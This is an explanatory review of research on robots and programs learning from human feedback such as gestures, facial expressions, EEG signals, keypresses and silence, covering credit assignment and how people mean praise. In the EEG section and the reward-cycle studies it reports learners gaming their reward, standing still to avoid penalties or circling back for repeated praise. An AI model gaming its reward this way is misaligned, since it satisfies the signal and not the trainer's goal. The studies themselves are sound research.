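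The program adds this number to the state, next to the current grip, rather than using it as a reward. The reward comes from the space bar, which the user presses when the arm behaves wrongly. If the arm moves forward with the wrong grip while the user's thumb is down, the user presses the bar, and the program lowers the value of moving forward in the state "this grip, −1". If the arm moves forward while the thumb is up, the user doesn't press the bar. After enough examples, the arm changes grip until the number is +1. Since nothing in the program defines +1 as good, a user who consistently reversed the two gestures should be able to train it just as well.

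Alonso compared this gesture agent with one that had no gesture input and one that knew the object's size. Each agent did three runs of 15 grasps, and the user didn't know which agent was running. The gesture agent needed about half as many presses as the agent without gesture input, and about as many as the one that knew the object's size.

The gestures reduced the number of presses, but the user also had to keep a thumb up or down for a sensor that the program read ten times a second. The agent without gestures was also a weak baseline. It had no information about which object was on the table, so almost any input related to the object would have helped. The test seems to have involved only one user. Alonso calls the thumb gestures implicit feedback, although the user makes them deliberately.

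*Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions* (Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2020) extends the idea to gestures that tell a robot what to do next. The robot can distinguish the gestures and treats them as instructions, but it has to learn which action each one stands for. It does this while learning the task, using a programmed reward function, a person's "correct" or "wrong", or both.

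The advantage comes from sharing information between situations. In a maze with 20 junctions where the robot can turn left or right, it has to learn the correct turn at each junction separately if it has no instructions. If a person points left at ten junctions and right at the other ten, the robot only has to learn what two gestures mean. Each time it turns left after the first gesture and gets a good result, it has more evidence that this gesture means "turn left". A few junctions may be enough to establish the meaning, and the robot can then follow the gesture at a junction it has never visited.

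Najar and colleagues tested the method on simulated object sorting and maze navigation, including cases with missing and mistaken signals, and then on a real robot. They report that the instructions sped up learning and reduced the number of teaching signals needed, even though nobody had programmed what the instructions meant. People can therefore use whichever gestures they prefer, as long as the robot's sensors can tell the gestures apart.

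The method still needs a source of reward with a known meaning, just as Alonso's arm needed the space bar. A robot that misunderstood "wrong" would also learn incorrect meanings for the gestures. The robot also has to know that a movement was meant as an instruction and not, for example, as a wave to a friend at the door.

### People who teach with their faces

A camera can pick up both deliberate and unintended facial expressions. The simplest way to use them is to run an existing expression classifier and assign each expression a value by hand. Arakawa and colleagues did this with a small wheeled robot in a physical maze. A neural network sorted the user's expression into one of eight categories. "Happy" counted as +1, while anger, contempt, disgust, fear and sadness each counted as −1. Neutral and surprise were assigned neither value.

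The robot learned with DQN-TAMER, which combines two estimates of how good an action is. One is Q, the long-run value that the robot learns from the maze's own rewards, such as reaching the goal. The other is H, a prediction of the person's feedback, which it learns with TAMER. In each state, the robot picks the action with the highest total:

total = α_Q × Q(s, a) + α_H × H(s, a)

Both weights start at 1, but α_H shrinks by 0.01% at every step and reaches half its starting value after about 6,900 steps. The person's facial expressions therefore have the most influence early on, when the robot has learned the least about the maze. By the time the person has lost interest, the robot relies mainly on Q.

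The classifier reversed the sign of the feedback about 15% of the time, but Arakawa and colleagues report that the robot still learned well. If such errors are spread evenly, they only slow the learning, as with misread touches. A user whose resting face looks sad to the classifier would be a more serious problem, since the robot would be punished constantly whatever it did. The only evidence from the real robot is a filmed demonstration, with no comparison run in which the camera was off. That comparison matters because the robot also learns from the maze itself and should eventually find the goal without seeing anyone's face. The paper's systematic experiments used programs in place of people.

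Li and colleagues collected far more data, from 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 at the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam. The visitors trained a character in a version of *Super Mario* for up to 15 minutes, pressing one key for good behaviour and another for bad while a camera recorded their faces. The researchers told some of them that their expressions would also train the character, but only the keys had any effect. Some visitors also saw a leaderboard comparing their character's score with those of family or friends training in the same room.

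The researchers excluded 63 visitors, some of whom had misunderstood the instructions or pressed keys at random. They then extracted the two seconds of video around each keypress, which gave them about 207,000 clips. They trained a neural network to tell from a clip whether the person had pressed "good" or "bad", and tested it on people who weren't in the training data. Random guessing would be right about half the time.

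| | Visitors told to use keys only | Visitors also told to use their faces |
|---|---|---|
| Without leaderboard | 66% | 70% |
| With leaderboard | 73% | 78% |

Telling people to use their faces made their expressions easier to read, and the videos showed more movement around the mouth. But a leaderboard helped more than the instruction did, so some of the improvement came from people caring more about the result, not only from deliberate expressions.

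To find out whether this accuracy was enough for learning, Li and colleagues replayed the recorded sessions and replaced each keypress with the network's guess. In the group with both the leaderboard and the instruction, the character reached a score of around 10, compared with around 20 when it learned from the actual "good" and "bad" keypresses. In the other three groups, learning from faces was only a little better than learning from random feedback, so guesses that are 73% accurate can still be nearly useless for learning.

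The replay also made the task easier than it would be in a home. The network was given only clips in which the person was judging the character's behaviour and pressing a key to record that judgement, so it never had to distinguish smiles about the game from unrelated ones. Li and colleagues give this as one reason for not yet testing the system live.

In some applications, the expression is closer to what the designers care about. A happy face is only indirect evidence that a robot in a maze took the right turn, but a child's mood is part of what an encouraging robot is supposed to improve. Li and colleagues describe a chess companion for children, by Leite and colleagues, that tried different ways of showing empathy and used the change in the child's mood as its reward. They also describe a tutoring robot, by Gordon and colleagues, that learned from the expressions of 34 preschool children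 over two months and adapted how it motivated each child.

### EMPATHIC: learning from people who aren't teaching

*The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for learning from people who are not trying to teach. The researchers first record people watching a machine whose true rewards are known, and use the recordings to train a mapping from reactions to rewards. They then apply the mapping to new reactions, where the rewards are unknown.

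For the first stage, 17 people, mostly computer science students, watched a simulated taxi drive around an 8 × 8 grid. Each had $12 in poker chips and paid $4 to lease a taxi for each of three sessions. The taxi earned $6 when it picked up a passenger, lost $1 when it hit a roadblock and lost $5 when it hit a parked car. These amounts were also the rewards that the mapping had to recover. At the end, participants received the value of their remaining chips as a gift card.

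The researchers told participants only that their reactions were being recorded "for research purposes". Events could be labeled by their effect on participants' pay. If a participant wants to be paid, a passenger is good news and a parked car is bad news, so nobody has to press a button to confirm it.

The design also encouraged people to care about the taxi and react to it. Participants chose their own vehicle, although the choice only changed its appearance. The taxi headed at random for a passenger, a roadblock or a parked car, and sometimes changed its target along the way, which repeatedly raised and disappointed participants' hopes.

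#### Could people read the reactions?

Before training a network, the six researchers tried the task themselves. Each watched recordings of the participants' faces next to a version of the game in which coloured shapes hid what the objects were. They then ranked the three kinds of object from best to worst. The score was Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair:

tau = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / total number of pairs

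Three objects form three pairs. Ordering two pairs correctly and one incorrectly gives a score of (2 − 1) / 3 = 0.33, and random guessing averages 0. The researchers' mean score was 0.209, or about 60% of pairs in the right order, and one researcher scored below zero. The best scored 0.569, or about 78%, and was the only one whose result was clearly better than chance after a correction for testing six people.

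So the faces contained usable information, but it was so weak that most of the people who designed the study could hardly use it. Their performance is a fairer standard for the software than perfect accuracy.

#### From a face to a reward

The program OpenFace processes 30 video frames a second and measures head position and the activity of small facial movements, such as raising the inner eyebrow or pulling up the corners of the mouth. The network doesn't classify these movements as emotions. To detect nods and shakes, the software subtracts the person's usual head position and measures how quickly the head moves back and forth over the last 50 frames. It then merges neighbouring frames by keeping the highest value of each measurement.

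Each input covers 13 merged frames, the one at the moment of the event and the 12 that follow. The researchers had found that reactions tended to occur between 2.8 seconds before an event and 3.6 seconds after it, and they searched that range for the best window. Because the network needs the later frames, it can only judge an event after a short wait.

Each merged frame contributes 35 numbers about the face and 54 about the head, for a total of 1,157 across all frames. From these, the network estimates the probability of each of the three rewards, +6, −1 and −5. It receives no information about the taxi or the grid, so it cannot learn to recognise a passenger on the screen, and the researchers can use the same mapping for a different task.

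A single estimate is unreliable, so the system combines many. There are six ways to assign the three rewards to the three objects, and it starts by giving each a probability of 1/6. Suppose the taxi picks up a passenger and then hits a parked car, and the network gives these estimates from the viewer's face:

| Event | Probability of +6 | Probability of −1 | Probability of −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
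| Parked car | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

The correct assignment makes the passenger worth +6 and the parked car −5, and its score is 0.50 × 0.45 = 0.225. The system calculates the same product for the other five assignments and divides each score by the total, 0.705. The correct assignment now has a probability of 0.32, up from 0.17. The next most likely, which swaps the parked car and the roadblock, has 0.25. If later reactions also favor the correct assignment, the gap will keep growing, even though no single facial reaction is convincing by itself.

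#### How well it worked

Cui and colleagues tested the mapping in three ways. First, they tested it on one session from each of the 17 participants, which they had kept out of the training data. The rankings were better than chance (p = 0.0024). During training, the network had also learned to predict smiles, frowns, nods and similar gestures, which two researchers had marked in the videos. Without this extra training task, the rankings were still better than chance (p = 0.0207). The mapping failed mostly on participants whom the researchers had also found hard to read.

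In the second test, which was live, ten new people each watched one session while the taxi updated its six probabilities and drove according to the most likely assignment. The taxi earned more than one that drove at random in nine of the ten sessions, and in seven it ended up favouring rewards that lead to the best behaviour. It became confident that passengers were worth the most in only three sessions.

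This test is encouraging but informal. Because of the pandemic, the ten viewers were friends of the researchers, watching at home. They were unpaid and hadn't practised driving the taxi. Cui and colleagues suspect that both changes made the results worse, which is plausible, since people with no money at stake have less reason to react visibly. But friends may also have been more attentive than ordinary users.

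For the third test, 14 of the original participants watched a real robot arm sort objects on a table. They earned $2 when it put a can into the recycling bin and lost $1 when it put in anything else. The mapping, trained only on the taxi, gave each moment of video a score for how positive the reaction looked. Cui and colleagues averaged the scores over each of eight arm movements and over everyone who had watched it. The resulting ranking of the movements agreed fairly well with the true ranking (tau of 0.70).

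That figure is higher than those for the taxi partly because it pools many faces. A robot at home usually has one owner, and the rankings from individual participants varied a lot. Most of the training data also came from the same people who later watched the arm, so the test shows transfer to a new task but not to new people.

Cui and colleagues also trained networks to predict quantities other than reward, including the Q-value and advantage of each action, but these networks did no better on new data than always predicting the average. The researchers think the labels may be the problem, because two neighbouring moments can look almost identical on video and still have different values. A passenger pickup stands out much more clearly. The experiment therefore shows only that rewards for isolated events were easier to recover with this method, and doesn't settle whether a wince reflects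 reward or advantage.

Finally, the participants sat in a quiet room with nothing to do but watch the screen. Someone cooking dinner while a robot clears the table will mostly react to other things, and a mapping trained on attentive viewers cannot separate those reactions from reactions to the robot.

### What smiles and nods are worth

Cui and colleagues' marked videos can also be used to check the assumption that a happy face means +1. Frowning was associated with bad events and nodding with good ones, and both typically began about a second and a half after the event. Smiles were among the most common reactions but had no strong connection with either kind of event. A hand-made table like the one for the maze robot would have counted these smiles as praise for both passengers and collisions.

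The dance lesson gave similar results in a more natural setting. Hayes and colleagues programmed the robot to make deliberate mistakes and didn't tell participants that the study was about their reactions. Two people counted the participants' expressions and movements while the robot danced. The numbers below are averages for each stretch of dancing.

| Reaction | Robot correct | Robot wrong | Ratio |
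|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 0.07 | 0.15 | 2.1 |
| Nod | 0.07 | 0.13 | 1.9 |
| Frown | 0.21 | 0.53 | 2.5 |
| Scrunched eyebrows | 0.06 | 0.26 | 4.3 |
| Head shake | 0.01 | 0.21 | 21 |
| All recorded reactions | 1.09 | 2.23 | 2.0 |

In Hayes and colleagues' counts, smiles and nods were about twice as frequent when the dancing robot was wrong, although they write that both commonly accompanied correct dancing. People reacted about twice as much overall during mistakes, so smiles and nods were almost no help in this study in telling whether the robot had made a mistake. Even frowns increased only slightly more than reactions overall, and the head shake was by far the most useful sign.

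These ratios are rough because there were only 11 participants. The researchers counted reactions over the whole sequence for an arm or leg, not for each movement, so some nods may have been approval of the correct parts of a flawed dance. One person nodded after every correct step on a limb that the robot had previously got wrong, and stopped when the robot made another mistake.

Participants also differed greatly in how expressive they were. Three hardly reacted, even to mistakes they had noticed, while one reacted more than twice as much as the average. Another frowned, sighed, closed their eyes, looked away and frowned again, then told the robot that it had danced correctly. A system that learns from faces may therefore work well for one family member and fail for another. It could at least detect the problem by comparing its predictions with the person's occasional explicit answers.

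### Brain signals

An electroencephalogram (EEG) could in principle provide feedback from people whose faces show little. Electrodes on the scalp measure small voltage changes from the activity of many brain cells. When people notice a mistake, their own or someone else's, the average recording shows a characteristic pattern within about half a second. This pattern, called an error-related potential, is a form of implicit feedback, like a wince.

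To turn EEG responses to errors into a reward, a system first needs labelled examples. In a typical calibration, a person watches a simulated arm reach for a target while the experimenters make some of its movements wrong. The software cuts out the stretch of EEG after each movement and labels it "correct" or "error". A classifier trained on these examples then estimates from new EEG the probability that the person saw an error. The system can give the arm a reward of −1 when that probability is above a threshold, or use the probability itself as a graded penalty.

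A single response is much harder to detect than the average over many, because other brain activity, blinks and tense muscles also produce voltages at the electrodes. When errors are rare, most of a classifier's alarms can be false. Suppose a classifier detects 80% of errors and wrongly flags 20% of correct movements, and the arm makes 10 errors in 100 movements. It flags 8 of the errors and 18 of the 90 correct movements, so fewer than a third of its alarms are right. If the arm improves to one error in 100 movements, only about 4% of the same classifier's alarms are right.

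The arm can still learn, because it averages over many attempts. A wrong movement receives −0.8 on average and a correct one −0.2, so the correct one remains the better choice. But because even correct movements have a negative average reward, the arm can avoid all punishment by standing still if the system reads the EEG only after movements. This is a form of reward hacking, and the designers could prevent it by adding 0.2 to every movement's reward. They would need to know the false-alarm rate, which may change as the person gets tired or the electrodes shift.

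Classification accuracy alone therefore isn't enough to judge an EEG-trained arm. As with the museum visitors' faces, the useful comparison is with the same learner trained once on perfect feedback and once on random feedback. For EEG, a third run should use button presses as feedback, because a person might find pressing a button easier than wearing an electrode cap and sitting through a calibration.

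## Finding which action a reaction was about

In the taxi game and the EEG calibration, the experimenters knew when each event happened and looked for a reaction around that moment. A robot in everyday use has to work backwards from a "good" or a smile to the action that caused it.

Matching a reaction to an action is harder when the robot acts faster. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, had people train a program called TAMER on two games, using one key for praise and another for criticism. In Tetris, TAMER placed less than one piece a second, so people could judge each placement separately. In Mountain Car, where a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, it chose an action about every 150 milliseconds. People can't press a key for each action at that speed, so TAMER needed a rule for dividing the praise or criticism from one keypress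 among several actions.

### Dividing the credit

People need time to see what happened, judge it and respond. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, put the typical delay at about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. Knox and Stone also rule out delays under 0.2 seconds, based on a psychology experiment that timed people's responses in visual searches. These limits suit an attentive person with a finger on a key, but facial reactions can be spread over several seconds, as Cui and colleagues found with the taxi game.

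TAMER uses a delay distribution, which is an assumption about how likely each delay is. An action's credit is the probability that the person was reacting to it:

credit = probability that the delay is between (time since the action ended) and (time since it began)

Suppose a robot starts a new action every 0.2 seconds and a person presses "good" at 10.0 seconds. If the person's reaction time is equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, they are reacting to something that happened between 9.2 and 9.8 seconds. The actions that started at 9.2, 9.4 and 9.6 each fill a third of that period, so each gets a third of the credit. The action that started at 9.8 gets none, because the person couldn't have responded to it yet.

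Suppose this person reacts after 0.7 to 1.3 seconds, half a second slower than the program assumes. The second column below shows the credit the program gives, and the third shows the credit it should give.

| Action starts at | Delay of 0.2–0.8 s | Delay of 0.7–1.3 s | Delay of 0.2–4 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.6 s | 0 | 17% | 5% |
| 8.8 s | 0 | 33% | 5% |
| 9.0 s | 0 | 33% | 5% |
| 9.2 s | 33% | 17% | 5% |
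| 9.4 s | 33% | 0 | 5% |
| 9.6 s | 33% | 0 | 5% |
| 9.8 s | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The program gives five-sixths of the credit to actions the person was not reacting to. This does little harm if the robot was driving forward the whole time, since all the candidate actions are then the same. It does the most harm just after the robot changes actions, which is also when people are likely to react.

The machine can add to the delay. In *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, the wheeled robot Nexi took a moment to move visibly after each change of action, so some feedback went to the wrong action. The researchers made each turning action last 2.5 seconds and all other actions 1.5 seconds, which gave the trainer time to see and respond to each one.

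People can also give feedback before the action they mean to reward. Thomaz and Breazeal found that people gave rewards in anticipation of good actions, according to *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015). If someone says "good" as a robot turns away from the wrong door, a rule that assigns feedback only to past actions may credit the robot's approach to that door.

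Smaller errors in the assumed delay seem tolerable. Arakawa and colleagues simulated a trainer whose feedback on a maze arrived zero, one or two steps late, with probabilities of 30%, 60% and 10%. Because of these delays, a program that simply added the feedback to the reward for the current step learned only about as well as one with no feedback. DQN-TAMER spread the feedback over recent steps and learned faster, even though it treated all three delays as equally likely. This misplaces only about 27% of the credit, compared with 83% in the example above.

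Spreading credit across nearby actions works because the errors can average out. If a person praises a robot for beeping, the beep receives some credit each time, while the actions around it vary. But if the robot always nods just before it beeps, no amount of praise will show which of the two the person likes.

A designer who doesn't know the delay can use a wider window. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) allowed for delays of 0.2 to 4 seconds. In the example, this would divide the credit among 19 actions, as the last column of the table partly shows. A wider window is more likely to include the action the person was reacting to, but each reaction gives less information about any one action. With 15 minutes of feedback, people trained the program to play an Atari bowling game, often better than they could play it themselves. So the wide window was workable in this game,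 although other parts of the design, such as training the network on game images beforehand, may explain much of the success.

### Eligibility traces and longer stretches of behaviour

Another approach is an eligibility trace, a fading record of recent actions. At each step, the program multiplies the record by a number λ, slightly below 1, and adds the latest action. When feedback arrives, it changes the probability of each recorded action in proportion to what remains of that action's entry. A trace has no sharp cut-off, and λ determines how far back the feedback reaches.

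MacGlashan and colleagues used two traces when they tested COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. The trainer held a game controller with buttons for +1, −1 and +4. The +1 and −1 buttons used a trace with λ = 0.95, in which an action loses half its weight in just under half a second and has about 21% left after one second. The +4 button used a trace with λ = 0.9999, in which an action keeps about 70% of its weight after two minutes. To allow for the trainer's reaction time, the program added each action to the traces six steps (about 0.2 seconds) late.

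The long trace lets a person reward a whole sequence of actions. The trainer first taught the robot to follow a pink ball, then used the ball to lead it to a cylinder and pressed the +4 button. Afterwards, the robot drove to the cylinder without the ball. TAMER, which doesn't let a trainer reinforce a long history of actions, failed to learn from the same lesson, as MacGlashan and colleagues had expected. The only trainer was one of the researchers, who knew what each button did, so the test doesn't show whether an ordinary owner would choose the right button.

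The difference matters because people often judge a result rather than a movement. Suppose a robot arm spends one second reaching for a can, one second grasping it and one second lifting it. Half a second later, while the arm is holding still, its owner says "good". With an assumed delay of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, half of the credit goes to the end of the lift and half to holding still. None goes to the reach or the grasp, though the lift depended on both. TAMER also can't pass the praise back to those steps, because it chooses actions by the feedback it expects for each one and doesn't count what follows.

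A trace with λ = 0.9999 would credit all 90 decisions almost equally, but it would also credit whatever the arm did in the minutes before. If the arm knocked over a glass and then picked up the can, "good" would strengthen both actions. Ideally, the software would credit only the decisions from the start of the reach to the end of the lift. That would require dividing behaviour into the same units as the person, who may have meant "you picked up the can" or "you finally stopped spilling things".

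### What silence means

Many actions get no reaction, as with Cobot. TAMER makes no change when there is no feedback because, as Knox and Stone explain, the trainer may not be paying attention or may have stopped training, satisfied with the result. But a lack of reaction can be informative if the person is watching. For example, when a dog trainer gives treats for success and ignores mistakes, the dog can learn from not getting a treat.

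Loftin and colleagues studied this with a game in which people taught a cartoon dog to chase away rats. A rat appeared every two seconds at one of 12 points around the screen, and the dog ran up, down, left or right. Since the dog made only one choice per rat, there was little doubt which action the feedback was about, though a late keypress could still count towards the next action.

Loftin and colleagues classified each training session by whether the person responded to more than half of the dog's correct choices, and whether they responded to more than half of its wrong ones. In 125 sessions, people usually rewarded correct choices and ignored wrong ones. In 93 they usually responded to both, in six they mostly punished, and in three they rarely responded to anything. Many of these volunteers came from dog-training communities, where rewarding without punishing is common. When the researchers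 recruited paid online workers instead, the workers usually responded to both correct and wrong choices in about 86% of sessions and mostly gave rewards in 11%.

To interpret silence, their model uses three numbers: ε, the chance that the trainer misjudges an action, μ⁺, the chance of no response to an action that seems correct, and μ⁻, the chance of no response to one that seems wrong. The chance of silence is then

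after a correct action: (1 − ε) × μ⁺ + ε × μ⁻

after a wrong action: ε × μ⁺ + (1 − ε) × μ⁻

The table uses ε = 0.05 and sets μ⁺ and μ⁻ to 0.1 or 0.9, depending on the trainer's style. The last column assumes a prior probability of 0.5 that the action was right.

| Trainer | Silence after a correct action | Silence after a wrong action | Chance the action was correct, given silence |
|---|---|---|---|
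| Mostly rewards | 14% | 86% | 14% |
| Mostly punishes | 86% | 14% | 86% |
| Does both | 10% | 10% | 50% |

Silence is therefore good evidence of a mistake from one trainer and of success from another. Loftin and colleagues built this model into an algorithm called SABL, which must be given the trainer's style in advance. A second version, I-SABL, infers the style. Once explicit feedback has shown which way the dog should run for some of the rats, it can check whether the trainer tends to go quiet after correct choices or after wrong ones.

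I-SABL gives each possible action a score. A reward adds to it, a punishment subtracts the same amount, and the effect of a silence depends on the trainer's inferred style. If that style were known to be the one in the first row of the table, a reward would change the score by ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.9 and a silence by ln(0.14 / 0.86) = −1.8, so each silence would count about 60% as much as a punishment.

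In a study with 43 users, 26 of whom completed at least one session, I-SABL learned the correct response to all 12 rat positions in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for SABL. This version of SABL assumed trainers respond equally often to right and wrong choices, so it learned nothing from silence. The two algorithms were about equally fast at getting half or three-quarters of the responses right. I-SABL's advantage appeared only later, which makes sense because it needs some explicit feedback before it can identify the trainer's style.

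These users were mostly dog trainers who gave rewards and few punishments, the kind of people whose silence is most informative. The advantage would probably be smaller among the online workers, who responded to most actions. An earlier study by the same researchers shows that recording silence isn't enough on its own. A program that ignored silence, as TAMER does, learned the whole task in 17% of sessions, and one that counted it as a reward of 0, as Cobot did, learned it in 19%.

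A program that misjudges whether its trainer mostly rewards or mostly punishes can do worse than one that ignores the trainer's silence. Loftin and colleagues tested this with simulated trainers who taught a program to reach a goal in a grid, with 192 possible tasks. With a trainer who mostly rewarded, the program identified the task after an average of 65 steps if it knew the trainer's style, 69 if it had to infer the style and 153 if it ignored silence. When it wrongly assumed that the trainer mostly punished, it failed in most runs.

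A trainer's style can also change. In about 7% of sessions in the first study with volunteers, people mostly gave rewards at first and later responded to mistakes as well. One participant ignored wrong choices throughout but rewarded correct ones only occasionally once the dog had improved. This person's silence was therefore much weaker evidence of a mistake later in training than at the start. The model cannot represent such a change.

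### Whether the person was paying attention

A robot that learns from silence can be misled by a distracted trainer. Suppose the robot assigns a 95% probability to an action being correct and assumes that its trainer teaches mostly by reward. The odds that the action is correct are 19 to 1, and each silence multiplies them by 0.14 / 0.86, or about 0.16. If the robot performs the action twice while the trainer is reading a message, the probability falls to 76% and then to 33%.

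Including whether the person is watching in the observation model would reduce this problem. A person who isn't watching is silent whether the action is right or wrong. If the robot uses a camera to estimate a 50% chance that the owner is watching, the chance of silence is 0.5 × 0.14 + 0.5 = 0.57 after a correct action and 0.5 × 0.86 + 0.5 = 0.93 after a wrong one. Two silences then reduce the robot's confidence only from 95% to 88%. If the chance that the owner is watching is zero, the silences don't change the robot's confidence.

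A camera could estimate attention from the direction of a person's eyes and head. AIhub's *Interview with Kate Candon* (2025) describes an online study in which people played a game with a robot while a camera recorded their faces. Candon's team could predict "decently well" which of the robot's behaviours people preferred from their facial reactions, gaze and head orientation. Predicting preferences is a different task from detecting distraction, and people playing a game have a reason to look at the screen. Gaze is also an imperfect guide to attention, since an owner may stare at a robot while thinking about work, or shout after hearing it break a plate in the next room.

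Nexi's trainer had a simpler solution, a button that switched training on and off. While training was off, the robot kept acting on what it had learned but learned nothing new. This works well for planned lessons, but not for a robot that is supposed to learn from ordinary reactions throughout the day.

If the trainer leaves permanently, the robot needs another source of information to keep learning. In Arakawa and colleagues' simulations, feedback stopped after 30 attempts at the task. A program that learned only from feedback then stopped improving, while DQN-TAMER continued to learn from the task's own rewards.

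Reactions to something other than the robot are harder to handle than silence, because they look like real feedback. A person may laugh at a joke on television half a second after the robot bumps into a chair. Under Knox and Stone's rule, the credits for recent actions always add up to 1, so the laugh has to count as feedback on those actions. A designer could reserve part of the credit for "none of these" and increase that part when the person is facing the television.

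Even a trainer who is watching the robot may be judging a different situation from the one its software has recorded. Nexi learned to move in relation to an object that the trainer carried, which it located with fixed cameras. When the object went out of the cameras' range, the robot kept using the object's last known position, while the trainer, who could still see the object, judged the robot by the object's actual position. This was the most common cause of failed training sessions, and the researchers added an alarm that sounded whenever the cameras lost the object.

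## What people mean by praise and scolding, and how algorithms interpret it

Once a robot's software has matched a "good" to an action, it still has to determine how the word should change the robot's behaviour. The person may be offering a reward for the robot to earn again, confirming that the action was correct, or remarking that it was better than last time. Each meaning calls for a different learning rule. Experiments in which people train simulated characters give some idea of which meanings people intend.

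### Teaching a simulated robot to bake

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal had 18 people teach Sophie, a simulated robot in a video game, to bake a cake. Sophie had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them with a spoon, transfer the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. At each step it could turn left or right, or pick up, put down or use an object. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, ended the attempt.

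Sophie learned by Q-learning. At any time, people could use the mouse to send a message, a number between −1 and +1, which the program treated as a reward. They could also click on an object to indicate that the message was about that object. The program treated these messages like any others, so the clicks only showed the researchers what people were trying to say. Participants earned between $5 and $10, depending on how much of the cake Sophie could bake alone, and all but one taught Sophie the task.

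The instructions described the messages as feedback, but many people also used them to tell Sophie what to do next. For eight of the 18 people, fewer than half of the messages about objects concerned the object Sophie had last used. Fifteen people praised an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf in front of Sophie. There was no achievement to praise, so they presumably meant "pick this up", but Q-learning credited the praise to whatever Sophie had just done.

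About 70% of the messages were positive. Most people favoured praise even in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still getting most things wrong. Several said in interviews that they thought Sophie would learn better from positive feedback. Thomaz and colleagues also suggest that people may have given up on scolding because Sophie didn't visibly react to punishment and they felt it was ignoring them. The study can't separate these explanations. But if praise was partly encouragement, a learner can't treat every positive number as marking a correct action.

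The number of feedback messages per action rose over the first three quarters of training, although the researchers had expected feedback to become rarer during a session, as it did with Cobot. People said they gave more feedback once they realised it was working. This took a while because a Q-learner's improvement often shows only when it starts a new attempt. They also stopped clicking on objects when they noticed that clicking made no difference. So people adapt to the learner, but not necessarily in ways that help it learn, since Q-learning benefits more from early feedback.

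The participants had some experience with machine learning, which they rated at 3.7 out of 7 on average. A software fault also interrupted four of the sessions. It is still striking that people used a single slider to give feedback, instructions and encouragement.

### Incentives or messages

When a parent gives a child a sticker for using the toilet, the parent may expect the child to do it again to get another sticker, or to conclude that using the toilet is the right thing to do. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), Ho, Littman and colleagues designed a task to tell these expectations apart. Ho, Cushman and colleagues republished the results with new experiments in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019).

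For a single choice, such as whether to press a lever, both expectations lead to the same teaching. They lead to different teaching when the learner can undo a step and repeat it. Suppose a dog gets a biscuit for every step along the path toward the house. If it only wants biscuits, it should walk back and forth on the path and never go in. Researchers call this a positive reward cycle, a sequence of actions that returns the learner to its starting point with a net gain. People who use rewards as incentives should avoid creating such cycles, but people who use them as messages have no reason to, because "that was the right step" remains true however often the dog takes it.

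The task used a virtual garden of nine tiles. The dog started in the bottom left corner and had to go up two tiles and right two to reach the house, avoiding four tiles of flowerbed. In the first experiment, 39 people each saw 24 different dogs take a single step, and these steps covered every possible move. They responded to each step on a scale from an electric shock (−1) through scolding, nothing and praise to a few treats (+1).

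Of these 39 people, 36 created at least one positive reward cycle. They thought dogs cared about praise, since 35 of them said a dog would prefer four praises and two scoldings to nothing at all. One such cycle went three steps along the path and then back to the start through the flowerbed. It earned an average of +1.20, even though two of its six steps were in the flowers.

People may see treats and shocks as incentives but praise and scolding as messages, so a scale containing all four could confuse them. Another 80 people therefore used a scale with either only physical consequences or only words. The results were almost the same, with cycles from 36 of the 40 people who used the physical scale and 35 of the 40 who used the verbal one.

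But people differed in what they praised. Fifteen of the original 39 mostly praised correct steps and punished wrong ones. Another 16 praised any step onto a path tile, even if the dog was walking away from the house. Their praise apparently meant "you're in a good place", not "that was the right move". A robot that interpreted it as approval of the move would learn that walking away from the house is as good as walking towards it.

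#### Teaching a learner that exploits praise

People might create cycles only because they haven't yet seen a learner exploit them. To test this, Ho, Cushman and colleagues had people train virtual dogs that really learned from the feedback. Each participant taught one of six programs for ten "days" of up to ten steps each. Four programs tried to collect as much reward as possible, and the other two treated feedback as evidence about which behaviour the person wanted. The experiment had three versions, with 180 participants in each.

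People taught all six programs to stay on the path, but were much more successful at getting the evidence-based learners to enter the house. The reward-collecting ones often turned back for more praise. In general, the better a program was at collecting reward, the harder it was to teach. The results were similar when the learner was a virtual four-year-old who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet.

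In simulations, the reward-collecting programs all learned the task from an artificial teacher that punished steps backwards or into the flowerbed and gave a large reward for reaching the house. Human teachers could have switched to this method, but they didn't reduce their praise for the intermediate steps when the learner exploited it. In one version, people even gave slightly more praise to the programs that planned ahead, which were the best at exploiting it.

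People did adapt to the learner in the kitchen study, but there they had to notice that a click had no effect, which is much easier than working out that a dog is walking backwards because of earlier praise. Some people might have worked that out if they'd had more than a hundred or so steps. The experiments show what people do by default, but not whether a short explanation would change it.

### The same step after different behaviour

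If praise only meant "correct", people would respond to an action the same way whatever the learner had done before. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this with another virtual dog, which had to reach a yellow tile as quickly as possible without crossing green ones. They told participants that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. A bad dog walked straight across the green tiles, an alright dog took a detour around them, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route.

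Participants watched the dog complete the task three times and rated every step on a scale from −50 to 50. The dog behaved as described in the first two rounds. In the third, every dog took the detour, so the researchers could compare ratings of the same first step.

That step received an average of +9.8 from people who had seen a bad dog, −18.3 from those who had seen an alright dog and −10.8 from those who had seen a good one. People therefore seem to praise a mediocre action when it is an improvement and criticise it when it isn't. Earlier studies had found that trainers give less praise over time, which could be due to fatigue, but fatigue can't explain a change from praise to criticism.

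People disagreed a lot, which the averages don't show. For the bad dog, the median was +24, far above the mean, so some people must have scolded the step even though it was an improvement. For a robot with one owner, it would be unclear whether that person would praise or scold such a step.

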